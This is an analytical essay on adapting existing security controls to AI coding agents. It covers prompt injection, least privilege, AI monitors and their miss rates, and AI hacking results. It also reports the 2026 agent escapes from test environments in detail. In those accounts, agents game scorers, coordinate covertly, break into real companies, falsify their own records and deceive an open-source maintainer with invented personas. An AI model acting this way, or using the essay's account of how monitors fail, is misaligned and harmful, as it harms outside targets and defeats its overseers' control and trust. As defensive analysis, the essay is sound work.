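The operating-system study leaves out coding agents on the grounds that companies usually control the environments they run in more tightly, but the same principles apply to them. More detailed advice is in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices from NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the US cyber-security agency (CISA). The term "super intelligence" in its full title means AI and doesn't imply a system more capable than people. US agencies have had to use the term since an executive order in September 2026.

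The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though they may also suit deployers. They include machines used once and then discarded, a strict list of permitted network addresses, and a monitored gateway for all other necessary traffic. The table combines such measures with the five principles and applies them to the coding agent's work on the payment module.

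| Existing control | Adapted form | Harm it limits | Harm left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff permissions | Access to the payment module for this job only, expiring when the job ends | A hidden instruction cannot reach payroll or customer records | The agent can still damage the module it has to edit |
| Sandbox | A fresh virtual machine for each job, which the company then deletes | Wiped files and planted programs disappear with the machine | The edited code leaves the sandbox, along with any flaw in it |
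| Firewall | A short list of permitted addresses, with name look-ups also going through the gateway | Theft of keys by email, web request or ping | Secrets hidden in permitted messages |
| Approved software list | Packages from the company's own copy of the registry, which the agent can read but not change | Fake packages with familiar-looking names | A malicious update to a package already on the list |
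| Protected settings | Permissions and monitoring rules on a machine the agent cannot write to | An agent giving itself more access, as Amp could | An administrator who sets the rules too loosely |
| Code review | A person who sees the actual changes and not just the agent's summary of them | Deleted tests and obvious sabotage | Subtle errors, especially late on a Friday |
| Logs and backups | Records written by the gateway, and quick restoration of earlier code | Long outages and uncertainty about what happened | Stolen data, which nobody can call back |

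The controls work best against harms unrelated to the job, such as stealing keys or wiping the customer database. The company can forbid those outright and lose very little. It still has to test and review the edited code.

The three agencies say that their guidance builds on existing practice, but that agents' autonomy and hacking ability raise new considerations. They tell organisations to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit configuration mistakes, so companies have to apply familiar controls more carefully. For example, a forgotten network connection might do no harm for years alongside an ordinary payroll program, which will probably never discover it, but a coding agent that needs a blocked package may find the connection in its first hour.

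The agencies also count an agent's action as a "control incident" only if it is significant and nobody told the agent to take it, so following an attacker's hidden instructions doesn't count. The distinction may be useful in a report afterwards, but the gateway blocks a forbidden message in either case.

### NIST's control overlays

NIST has been trying to turn the extension view into a detailed standard. Many organisations already use the security controls in its catalogue, SP 800-53. NIST is planning overlays for AI, which adapt a selection of those controls to a particular technology or setting. Its page on these overlays, *COSAiS Use Cases*, describes the catalogue as a basis for managing AI risks with methods similar to those used for any software.

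An outline from January 2026 suggests that NIST expected to change little in its existing controls, at least for simpler systems. NIST (2026) started with predictive AI, using the examples of a system that forecasts when machines will need repair and another that screens job applicants. It assumed that an organisation already had a standard set of controls in place. For all eleven sample controls in the outline, NIST proposed to adapt the explanation that accompanies the requirement, but it marked no changes to the wording of the requirement itself. For least privilege, the new explanation extends the rule to models and the automated pipelines around them, as well as to users.

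Agents are harder, and NIST put them last in its planned series, which is also running late. NIST first hoped to publish a draft for public comment early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. In its January outline, it moved this to the third quarter, which ended in June 2026, and planned to finish the whole series in 2027 if resources allowed. NIST last updated the project page in October 2026. By then it had renamed the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, in line with the executive order, but the page still listed only a concept paper and the January outline.

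NIST's method matches known attacks to controls, so the agent volume needs a good list of attacks on agents. NIST (2026) published a draft list in November and is taking comments until 18 December. For now, a company with a coding agent can borrow from the general catalogue but has no finished NIST overlay. Adapting the existing controls is therefore still partly a matter of research and drafting, though the delay doesn't show that the controls fail.

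### Control without alignment

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, defend a much wider version of the extension view. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They argue that besides aligning the model or having a person approve everything it does, organisations can audit a system before and after they start using it, monitor it for unusual behaviour, and restrict its access. Organisations can also use fail-safes and circuit breakers, which engineers in other fields have long used to stop a machine when something goes wrong.

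Narayanan and Kapoor go further in a companion essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), writing that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard", though they expect it to occupy many people. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan predicts that most future work will consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling it.

Their main reason for optimism is that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside it, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. This is a useful reply to arguments about self-improvement. A coding agent that becomes more capable doesn't automatically get the password to the payroll records, but it might find a flaw that lets it in without the password, or persuade an engineer to hand it over.

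Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will have such large advantages. They consider superintelligence incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition, so someone who thinks it is possible cannot simply rely on their judgment. They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critical essay, describes both predictions as already falsified or about to be. Persuasion matters here because several of the coding agent's controls end with a person deciding whether to approve something.

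The essay's main objection is to the word "normal". It says Narayanan and Kapoor infer from the gradual arrival of AI's effects that AI is continuous with earlier technologies, and from this that it is normal. Slow adoption would be a fact about institutions, so AI could take decades to spread and still differ in kind from electricity, because it does some of the thinking that earlier inventions only helped people do.

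Narayanan and Kapoor had already answered part of this objection in their guide, where they write that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They would have preferred the title "AI as Technology" if it had made their disagreement with talk of superintelligence clear enough. They want people to treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, and are not sorting inventions into normal and abnormal ones. Their reason is that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when developers build it. A long chain of decisions separates a new capability from its effects on society, and people can intervene at many points along it.

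This clears up the misunderstanding about the word, but it doesn't establish that control is easy. Slow adoption gives people valuable time to build controls, but it doesn't show that the controls will work. The claim that risks arise at deployment also seems to conflict with the 2026 escape at OpenAI, which happened during internal training and evaluation. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that running an agent with network access is already a kind of deployment. But then deployment begins well before a product reaches its first customer, and the chain of decisions is shorter than it looks.

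The objection also doesn't show that known controls will fail. Plutonium is an extraordinary material, but the people who guard it rely on fences, inventories and rules against entering the store alone. An extraordinary technology may likewise need only ordinary precautions, applied with unusual care. The comparison is limited, however, because a capable AI agent, unlike plutonium, might look for gaps in its controls.

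## Where existing controls need more than adjustment

Some existing controls have gaps because of the assumptions behind them. Engineers designed permissions and monitors for programs that do one job, keep commands separate from the text they process, and use data in ways an engineer can trace. AI agents break these assumptions, and several proposed fixes are still research problems. Security staff also tend to assume that attackers have limited skill and money, which became harder to believe during 2026.

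### Telling instructions from data

Many websites query their databases in a language called SQL. A poorly written website builds each query by pasting in whatever the visitor typed, so an attacker can type text that the database runs as a command. This attack, called SQL injection, is nearly 30 years old. According to David C, it peaked around 2010 and is now rare, because a decade of data leaks led to better practices. The main defence is the parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

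David C considers it dangerous to equate prompt injection with this problem, despite the resemblance, because doing so leads security staff to expect the same cure. A language model has no separate channel for commands. It receives the engineer's request and the library's documentation as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can make attacks harder by marking outside text and training the model to distrust it, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always get through.

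Separation would also have a bigger downside here. Website operators lose nothing by preventing visitors from writing database commands, but the company wants outside text to influence its coding agent. If the encryption library's documentation includes an instruction to rename a setting before upgrading, the agent has to follow it to finish the job.

David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", an assistant that strangers can always talk into misusing its real powers. He likes a simple rule from a discussion on X that while a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Applied strictly, this rule would prevent the payment job, because the company would never let the library's authors edit its payment module.

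A milder version splits the work between two agents. One has no permissions, and it reads the documentation and fills in a short form listing the old and new function names. The other sees only the form and edits the code. The company loses any information the form has no space for, such as a warning about a rare bug, and an attacker can still get a false function name onto the form.

CaMeL, which pairs a model with an ordinary interpreter, also limits what outside text can do. According to the Frontier Model Forum, CaMeL turns the user's request into a program in a restricted language and tracks where each piece of data came from, so outside text can't silently change the commands. This suits jobs whose steps are clear from the start. Moving to a new encryption library may not be one of them, because the next step can depend on an unexpected error message.

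### Permissions for a job that changes

The access an agent needs can change within a single job. The coding agent starts with access to the payment module, but halfway through, a failing test might show that the module depends on address-checking code in another folder. The agent then has to stop and wait for access. If the company had given it access to the whole code base from the start, a hidden instruction could have directed the agent to any part of it.

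The Frontier Model Forum discusses "adaptive least privilege", which means granting a permission when a step needs it and revoking it straight afterwards. Someone has to decide on each grant. If a job needs 30 grants and an engineer spends two minutes on each, that adds an hour of work and reduces the time the agent was meant to save. The Forum notes that the approach fits badly with recurring tasks, such as updating a calendar every day from an inbox, which are a main reason for having an agent.

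Another proposal, which the Forum thinks may suit higher-risk uses, is never to give one agent all three parts of the lethal trifecta. The coding agent needs private code and outside documentation, so the company would remove its ability to contact outsiders. The agent could no longer send bug reports to the library's maintainers, but it would lose little else. The same rule would prevent an agent that answers customers' emails using their account records from doing its job, because it needs all three.

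### Monitors that are themselves AI models

The company could have a second AI model approve the requests instead of interrupting an engineer. Claude Code already combines a model's assessment of actions with permission rules and an optional sandbox. A model can judge things that are hard to put into a rule, such as whether an email is a bug report or a leak. But it might judge the same email differently another time, and nobody has a precise specification to test it against.

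Conventional security also relies on probabilities, but the odds are much better. An attacker who guesses a million 128-bit encryption keys a second for a billion years has about a one in ten thousand trillion chance of finding the right one. If a monitoring model misses one attack in a hundred, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. A good attacker would do better by learning from the attempts that nearly worked. However, David C points out that a series of failed tool requests may reveal such an attack before it succeeds.

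One cautious way to use a model as a monitor is to let it refuse requests that the fixed rules allow, but never allow requests that they forbid. Its mistakes then can't widen the agent's access, but they can interrupt the work. If the monitor wrongly refuses 1% of harmless requests, a job that makes 500 of them will be interrupted five times on average, and fewer than one such job in a hundred will finish without an interruption.

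### Rules that a computer can apply

Fixed rules are predictable, but someone has to write them in terms a computer can check. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a "semantic gap" between the level at which people state a policy and the level at which software can enforce it. Ordinary computers have several layers, each suited to its own kind of rule. The operating system can stop a browser from writing to a folder, while the browser controls which cookies go to which website. An agent goes straight from an instruction like "get the tests passing" to a terminal command, so there is no obvious layer at which to enforce a rule like "don't weaken the payment checks."

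Researchers have built systems that reliably enforce a formal policy once somebody supplies one. Others have used a language model to translate plain words into such a policy, but they lack a dependable way to check the translation. Ideally, for every state s that the agent could reach and every action a,

the plain-language policy permits a in s if and only if the formal policy permits a in s.

Nobody can check this directly, because plain language is ambiguous and any automated judge of its meaning will sometimes be wrong.

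The company could reduce the ambiguity by defining its terms in advance. It might define sensitive data as everything in the folders for keys, payroll and customers. That definition would miss a key that an engineer pasted into a code comment, and it would needlessly cover a test file of invented customers. The company could also replace free-form requests with a form with fields for the module, the packages and the recipients of the summary. That would make the right permissions much easier to work out, but engineers would lose much of the convenience of asking in plain language.

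### Labels that follow the data

The established way to secure information flow is to label data and pass the labels on to anything a program computes from it. For example, a total computed from a payroll file gets the label "payroll", so a monitor can keep it off the public website.

In an ordinary program, software can track which data contributes to which result. Nobody can yet do this reliably inside a language model, so the only safe assumption is that every input affects the whole output. If the inputs have the sets of labels L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ, the output gets all of them:

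L₁ ∪ L₂ ∪ … ∪ Lₙ.

After an hour's work, the coding agent has read private code, a stranger's documentation and perhaps a test key. Even an email containing only "All tests pass" would then be labeled "private", "untrusted" and "secret", and a strict monitor would block it from leaving the company. Because of this problem, which specialists call label explosion, a rule that only trusted code may enter the payment module would also block the agent's edits.

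One possible way to test whether an input influenced a model's action is to remove it, run the model again and see whether the action changes. Testing 40 documents this way takes at least 40 extra runs for each action. The test can also mislead, because if the same key appears in two files, removing either one may change nothing. Researchers might eventually trace influence through the model's internal workings instead.

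For now, people can authorise exceptions. An engineer could read the summary and release it, or decide to trust documentation that the library's maintainers have signed. But a signature only proves who wrote the documentation, not that it is safe. Approval requests were already using up the engineer's attention, and each exception takes more of it.

### A stronger and cheaper opponent

Safes are rated by how long they resist a burglar with particular tools. Security staff judge flaws in a similar way, usually without a number, when they decide which ones to tolerate. A small company might reasonably leave a flaw alone if exploiting it would take an expert several weeks, because few experts would bother. That reasoning depends on expert work being scarce and expensive.

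The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this kind of work on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network so far. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of compute, enough to hire an expert for half an hour at $100 an hour. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

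The network was a more realistic target than earlier ones. According to the abstract of the full report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), its design had gone through a security review, and nobody had deliberately planted a way in. No model had completed AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network until April.

The conditions still favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, and Thesis9 adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A security team might have noticed the intrusion and stopped it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its attempts, but a model with a true success rate of 78% would do the same about one time in twenty. The result therefore shows a high success rate on this network in these conditions, but it doesn't show that success was certain.

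AI models also still fail against some targets. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a set of tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither solved any of the "Elite" ones.

The safeguards offer less reassurance in the longer run, because they protect people only from models that keep them. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* describes AISI tests in which such models' safety measures were largely ineffective. The models were about four months behind the leading ones, compared with AISI's 2025 estimate of six to ten months. A fixed-length test run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, but $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI cautions that these results do not predict whether open-weight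 models will match the more recent jumps in ability.

The company could face an opponent inside or outside the sandbox. An outside attacker may soon be able to buy weeks of expert effort for less than the price of a laptop, and the company's own coding agent may run on a model with the same skills. Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the AISI result by saying that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

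### Proofs from an untrusted model

Defenders can use these models too. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checked security proofs for 123 open-source libraries. Work of this kind used to take experts years. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

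The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. These tests can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, whereas a proof covers all of them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs concern whether the compiled programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on any input under 64 MB, of which there are more than 2^500,000,000.

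As with proof-carrying code, nobody has to trust the author of the proof, in this case Claude. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) points out that a small, verified proof checker will reject any invalid proof a model writes. This is the most convincing case for the extension view. It also addresses the problem of the stronger opponent, because the guarantee doesn't depend on the attacker's skill. If no input under 64 MB can crash a library, neither an unskilled attacker nor GPT-6.2 Astra can find one.

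However, the guarantee applies only to particular entry points in a mathematical model of one kind of processor and operating system. It also does not rule out many other kinds of harm, since a library could send its user's keys to a stranger without ever crashing. astrangeattractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* predicts that AI will make specifications and proofs easier to produce, but that large projects and organisational inertia will remain obstacles for some time. Formal verification also does not prevent prompt injection, because nobody knows how to specify precisely which sentences in a document a model should act on.

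### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

Most software has no such proofs, so defenders have to find and fix its flaws. Language models have made the flaws much easier to find. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that on one academic test, the share of flaws that models could find rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026.

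Fixes have not kept up with discoveries. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source software, many of them through Project Glasswing, which gives security researchers access to the company's strongest models. Anthropic's public ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed and, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, listed another 4,866 as sent to the software's maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calculates that total findings had grown by nearly 12,000 since early September, while the number marked as fixed had grown by 15.

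VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and its figures are probably too pessimistic. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compares them with Anthropic's dashboard, which lists 629 flaws as patched out of 5,087 reported (Anthropic, 2026). The 629 includes flaws that maintainers fixed without answering the report. By that count, about 12% of reported flaws have been fixed, compared with 4% according to the ledger's markings. The ledger had also more than doubled since September, so many of the reports were probably only weeks old.

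Some vulnerability reports don't require a fix. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its findings directly to maintainers and warns that these may include false alarms. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, reviewed 34 reports and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor, but he still had to spend time on them. Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code* (2026) acknowledges that the bottleneck has moved from discovering flaws to verifying, sorting and patching them.

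AI can also write the patches, but few fully succeeded in one test. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six serious flaws. To count as successful, a patch had to close every known way of exploiting the flaw and break nothing else. Patches often closed only some of the routes, or passed the tests without fixing the underlying cause. Newer models may do better, but a bad patch is a risk in itself because people stop worrying about a flaw they think they have fixed.

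So far, attackers have made little use of these discoveries. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic. In the long run, defenders may benefit more than attackers, because a properly fixed flaw is closed to every attacker. But the next few years could be rough for any company that is slow to install updates.

### What would count as failing to adapt

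Whether existing controls are "adaptable" is a matter of degree, and it depends on the job. A company can compare the value of the agent's work, V, with the cost of the controls, C, and the expected loss that remains, which is the chance of a breach, p, times its cost, L. The controls are good enough for a job if

V − C − pL > 0.

The figures below are invented, but they show how the same change in attackers can matter for one job and not another.

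| Job | V | C | L | Net value if p is 1 in 10,000 | Net value if p is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the payment module | $2,000 | $600 | $5 million | $900 | −$3,600 |
| Edit the public help pages | $500 | $100 | $20,000 | $398 | $380 |

If cheap AI attackers make a breach ten times as likely, the company should stop using the agent on the payment module until it has better controls, but it can keep using the agent on the help pages. Tighter controls would reduce p, but they usually also raise C and lower V because they add interruptions, forms and approvals. This test also relies on an average, which is a poor guide to a disaster that nobody recovers from, so it cannot settle Yampolskiy's question.

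The extension view would be impossible to refute if every future invention counted as an adaptation. A language model that reliably separated instructions from data, for example, would be a new kind of model, not an adjusted firewall, and deployers would have to wait for a developer to build it. It seems fairer to judge the view by the controls that deployers can install around existing models.

By that standard, the view would be seriously weakened if companies had fully installed those controls and most valuable uses of agents still cost more than they earned, and weakened further if those losses grew with each new generation of models. Researchers could test this by attacking the same set of protected agents every few months with the best models available and checking whether the agents are still worth using.

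## The 2026 escapes from test environments, read both ways

In 2026, several organisations accidentally ran an uncontrolled version of such a test. They gave capable agents hacking exercises, and the agents went on to attack real companies and people. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and AISI have all acknowledged such incidents. People usually call them escapes, although some agents only used an internet connection that somebody had left open.

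Such exercises measure how dangerous a model could be, often before its developer releases it. Evaluators switch off the filters that block hacking, because the filters would hide what the model can do, and rely on the test environment to keep the attacks away from real targets.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The largest incident began with tasks that the agents couldn't do. On 8 May, according to OpenAI, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using files on the internet, but it had no internet access. It kept looking for a way to reach the files, and tried and failed to get online through the service that supplied software packages. Four days later, another agent left a note in that service asking for a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into an unplanned message board. By 26 May, agents were getting onto the internet. An internal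 team noticed some of this around then.

A clearer warning came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. Staff traced the activity to the test and saw that the agents were using the message board, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the package service. The next day, OpenAI discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the weak points it had found, and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

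On 8 July, agents again had internet access, through another previously unknown flaw. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into part of Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private code repositories. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions in its analysis.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert about OpenAI's internal systems led to another investigation, which found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in only when it contacted Hugging Face about those credentials. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July.

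Two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. The research model did most of the damage. Both ran without OpenAI's usual cyber safeguards, its standing instructions to stay within bounds, or the separate model that reviews risky actions in its products.

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' records at its offices for six days. They came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

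The agents were mostly trying to cheat. Many had impossible tasks because the flaw they had to exploit was unusable. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to generate the correct answers anyway. But they expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained the answers, so they attacked Hugging Face, largely to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not included that check, so the answers would have passed.

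OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join in when OpenAI let them work longer.

### Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how staff began searching 141,006 test runs on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents in six runs, the earliest from April. In each incident, Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions wrongly described everything as a simulation without internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm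 whose test environment it was using.

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It obtained credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on a public registry. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it in the hour or so before the registry removed it.
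- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

The two affected organisations that Anthropic first reached had not noticed anything. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but the total doesn't show how many runs had a connection open by mistake, so this figure doesn't measure how often Claude attacks outsiders when it can. Anthropic later widened the search to 481 million transcripts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Anthropic now counts four cases, all involving the same testing partner.

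Meta disclosed its incident on 5 August. Blunt Rochester (2026), a US senator, identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 in a letter to Meta's chief executive. The model got online during a test and, as Fortune (2026) reports, exploited a security flaw. Willison (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, quotes a Meta spokesperson who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular".

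Google's case became public in September, when *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reported that Gemini had broken into three companies. *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (TechSpot, 2026) places the break-ins in May, during another evaluation by Irregular. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said that Gemini had "guessed credentials to access websites it thought were part of the test" (Kitson, 2026, *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*).

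### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, but some used it in ways the test did not allow. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data transfers from a machine running a hacking exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* says that staff stopped every run and isolated the relevant machines within an hour of the alert. AISI had run the exercise 122 times with seven models and had disabled the developers' cyber filters. It found 19 actions that went beyond the test's limits, spread over ten runs.

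In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm, though it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI had never seen a clearer example of an agent showing sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without specific instructions to do so.

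Seventeen of the 19 actions came from Mythos 5, and the other two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. That implies nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) went out of bounds, compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (3%). The difference may not mean much, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. In some runs, faulty wording also led the agent to conclude that it had to go out of bounds to solve the exercise, but other agents misbehaved even though they had the information to solve it properly.

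### Which agents knew

An agent that mistakes a real company for part of an exercise needs better information and a closed connection. If an agent attacks a system even after identifying it as off limits, better information may only make the attack more effective.

The evidence about what the agents knew comes mainly from their reasoning, the text a model writes for itself before acting. This evidence is imperfect because a model may act on something it never writes down.

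| Incident | How the agents regarded their targets | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | As real and outside their task | About 700 joined the attack |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | As part of the exercise, then as real | Continued in all four runs |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Suspected they were real, then decided they were simulated | Continued |
| Anthropic, research model | As part of the exercise, then as real | Stopped |
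| Google | As part of the test, according to Google | Broke into three companies |
| Meta | Unclear | Broke into one organisation |
| AISI | Unclear, with mixed evidence | Targeted real people and projects |

The OpenAI escape is the clearest case of agents working against a boundary. METR found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating. Of 533 agents already active on the board, more than 90% quickly took part. Some agents also falsified parts of the records of their own actions. METR found small tests of this in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, all apparently meant to fool the automated scorer rather than people.

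Google's case is at the other end, if its account is right. Anthropic's three models fall in between. In two of its four runs, Opus 4.7 reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but later concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the machines gave the year as 2026. It's hard to say whether that was an honest mistake. As Anthropic acknowledges, a person who went to as much trouble as Mythos 5 to set up the necessary accounts would probably have realised that they were real.

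Meta's explanation covers how its model got online but not what the model took its target to be.

### Missing precautions

Many security specialists blamed the incidents on human carelessness. In August, Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* quoted Aviv Nahum, who runs the company Above Security and saw "preventable security mistakes" rather than "autonomous rebellion". Ram Varadarajan of Acalvio said that when safety testing depends entirely on the test environment, the weakness is the environment, not the model.

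Others were surprised that anyone found the escapes surprising. Snehal Antani, who runs Horizon3.ai, said in Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* that his team had seen similar breakouts in 2019, when a misconfigured firewall let a prototype get outside his co-founder's home network. He and Evan Peña, a founder of the security startup Armadin, recommend treating agents like employees who might turn against the company, by limiting their permissions and logging everything they do.

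The disclosures support much of this. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand, or watching the runs as they happened, would have exposed its problem sooner. AISI had no system designed to monitor the exercise while it ran. OpenAI gave many agents the same credentials for a shared service and let the run continue after the June alarm. The clean-up was also incomplete. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 19 July another internal model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to make itself an administrator.

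The problem may also be less widespread than it looks from the number of companies involved. Anthropic, Meta and Google all had their incidents in evaluations involving Irregular, so these cases may partly reflect one firm's mistakes. They are weaker evidence about AI agents in general than three unrelated failures would be.

This reading calls for some caution because most of the specialists Axios quoted work for security companies, which benefit if people think better security is the answer. It is also easier to call the escapes preventable after they have happened. Nobody could have patched the package service's flaws before anyone knew about them, although a second, independent barrier might have stopped the agents. And if well-funded organisations with excellent engineers make basic mistakes, ordinary deployers will make them too. Robert Costello of Merlin Group told Axios that he would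 expect frontier AI companies to lead in designing systems that assume human error, which seems a more useful standard than hoping people will be careful.

### Motivation that outlasts repairs

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, draws a different lesson. In an interview for *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* (Sabin, 1 September 2026), she called focusing solely on securing test environments a "losing battle". Developers can strengthen their sandboxes, she said, but agents will be much more capable in six months, and if they have the same motivations they will try their hardest to find new holes. She wants developers, researchers and governments to work out how to train models that aren't motivated to cheat, and to agree on enforceable minimum standards. Writing personally in Planned Obsolescence, she called the incident "a major warning shot" that might be the last.

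The best evidence for her view is that OpenAI's repairs worked only briefly. Staff found a compromised service, blocked the weak points and restarted the tests, but agents got out again a day later by another route. AISI's later network test also supports her claim about capability, since GPT-5.6 Sol never completed it and its successors always did.

OpenAI's account of how the behaviour developed supports the same conclusion. During training, a model attempts huge numbers of tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds, which makes whatever it did more likely in future. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to get the original, copied it and received the reward. In a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, agents probed systems they weren't meant to touch more often as training went on. No sandbox can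 fix that, because the model will still have the learned behaviour in its next environment.

However, the motivation may be easier to change than Cotra's warning suggests. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI gave agents the instructions and surrounding software from its products, and found that their tendency to attack out-of-bounds systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold. Anthropic's newest model stopped on its own when it realised that its target was real. (Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from three isolated incidents, and would have preferred the model to stop sooner.)

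A hundredfold reduction is impressive but might not be enough. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the experiments that led to the attack, and about 1,200 ended up on the board. A hundredfold drop in participation would still leave about 12. A single agent set up the main board, and a single agent first posted the working Hugging Face credentials, so 12 could be enough if they can reach the others.

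METR's evidence about motivation has limits too. OpenAI set the period under investigation and could redact the report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted. The investigators couldn't query the main model. They had too many long transcripts to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. One of the models they used had taken part in the attack, and although they don't think it deceived them, Cotra said there was no way to confirm this.

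### Whether containment failed or was never really tried

Against Cotra's pessimism, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* offers the reply that such failures show holes in particular barriers, not that containment is inherently ineffective. The package service, for instance, was inside the boundary, where agents could attack it, and was also connected to the outside. A design that followed the paper's principles would have either done without the service or treated it as part of the trusted computing base, kept it small and checked everything that passed through it.

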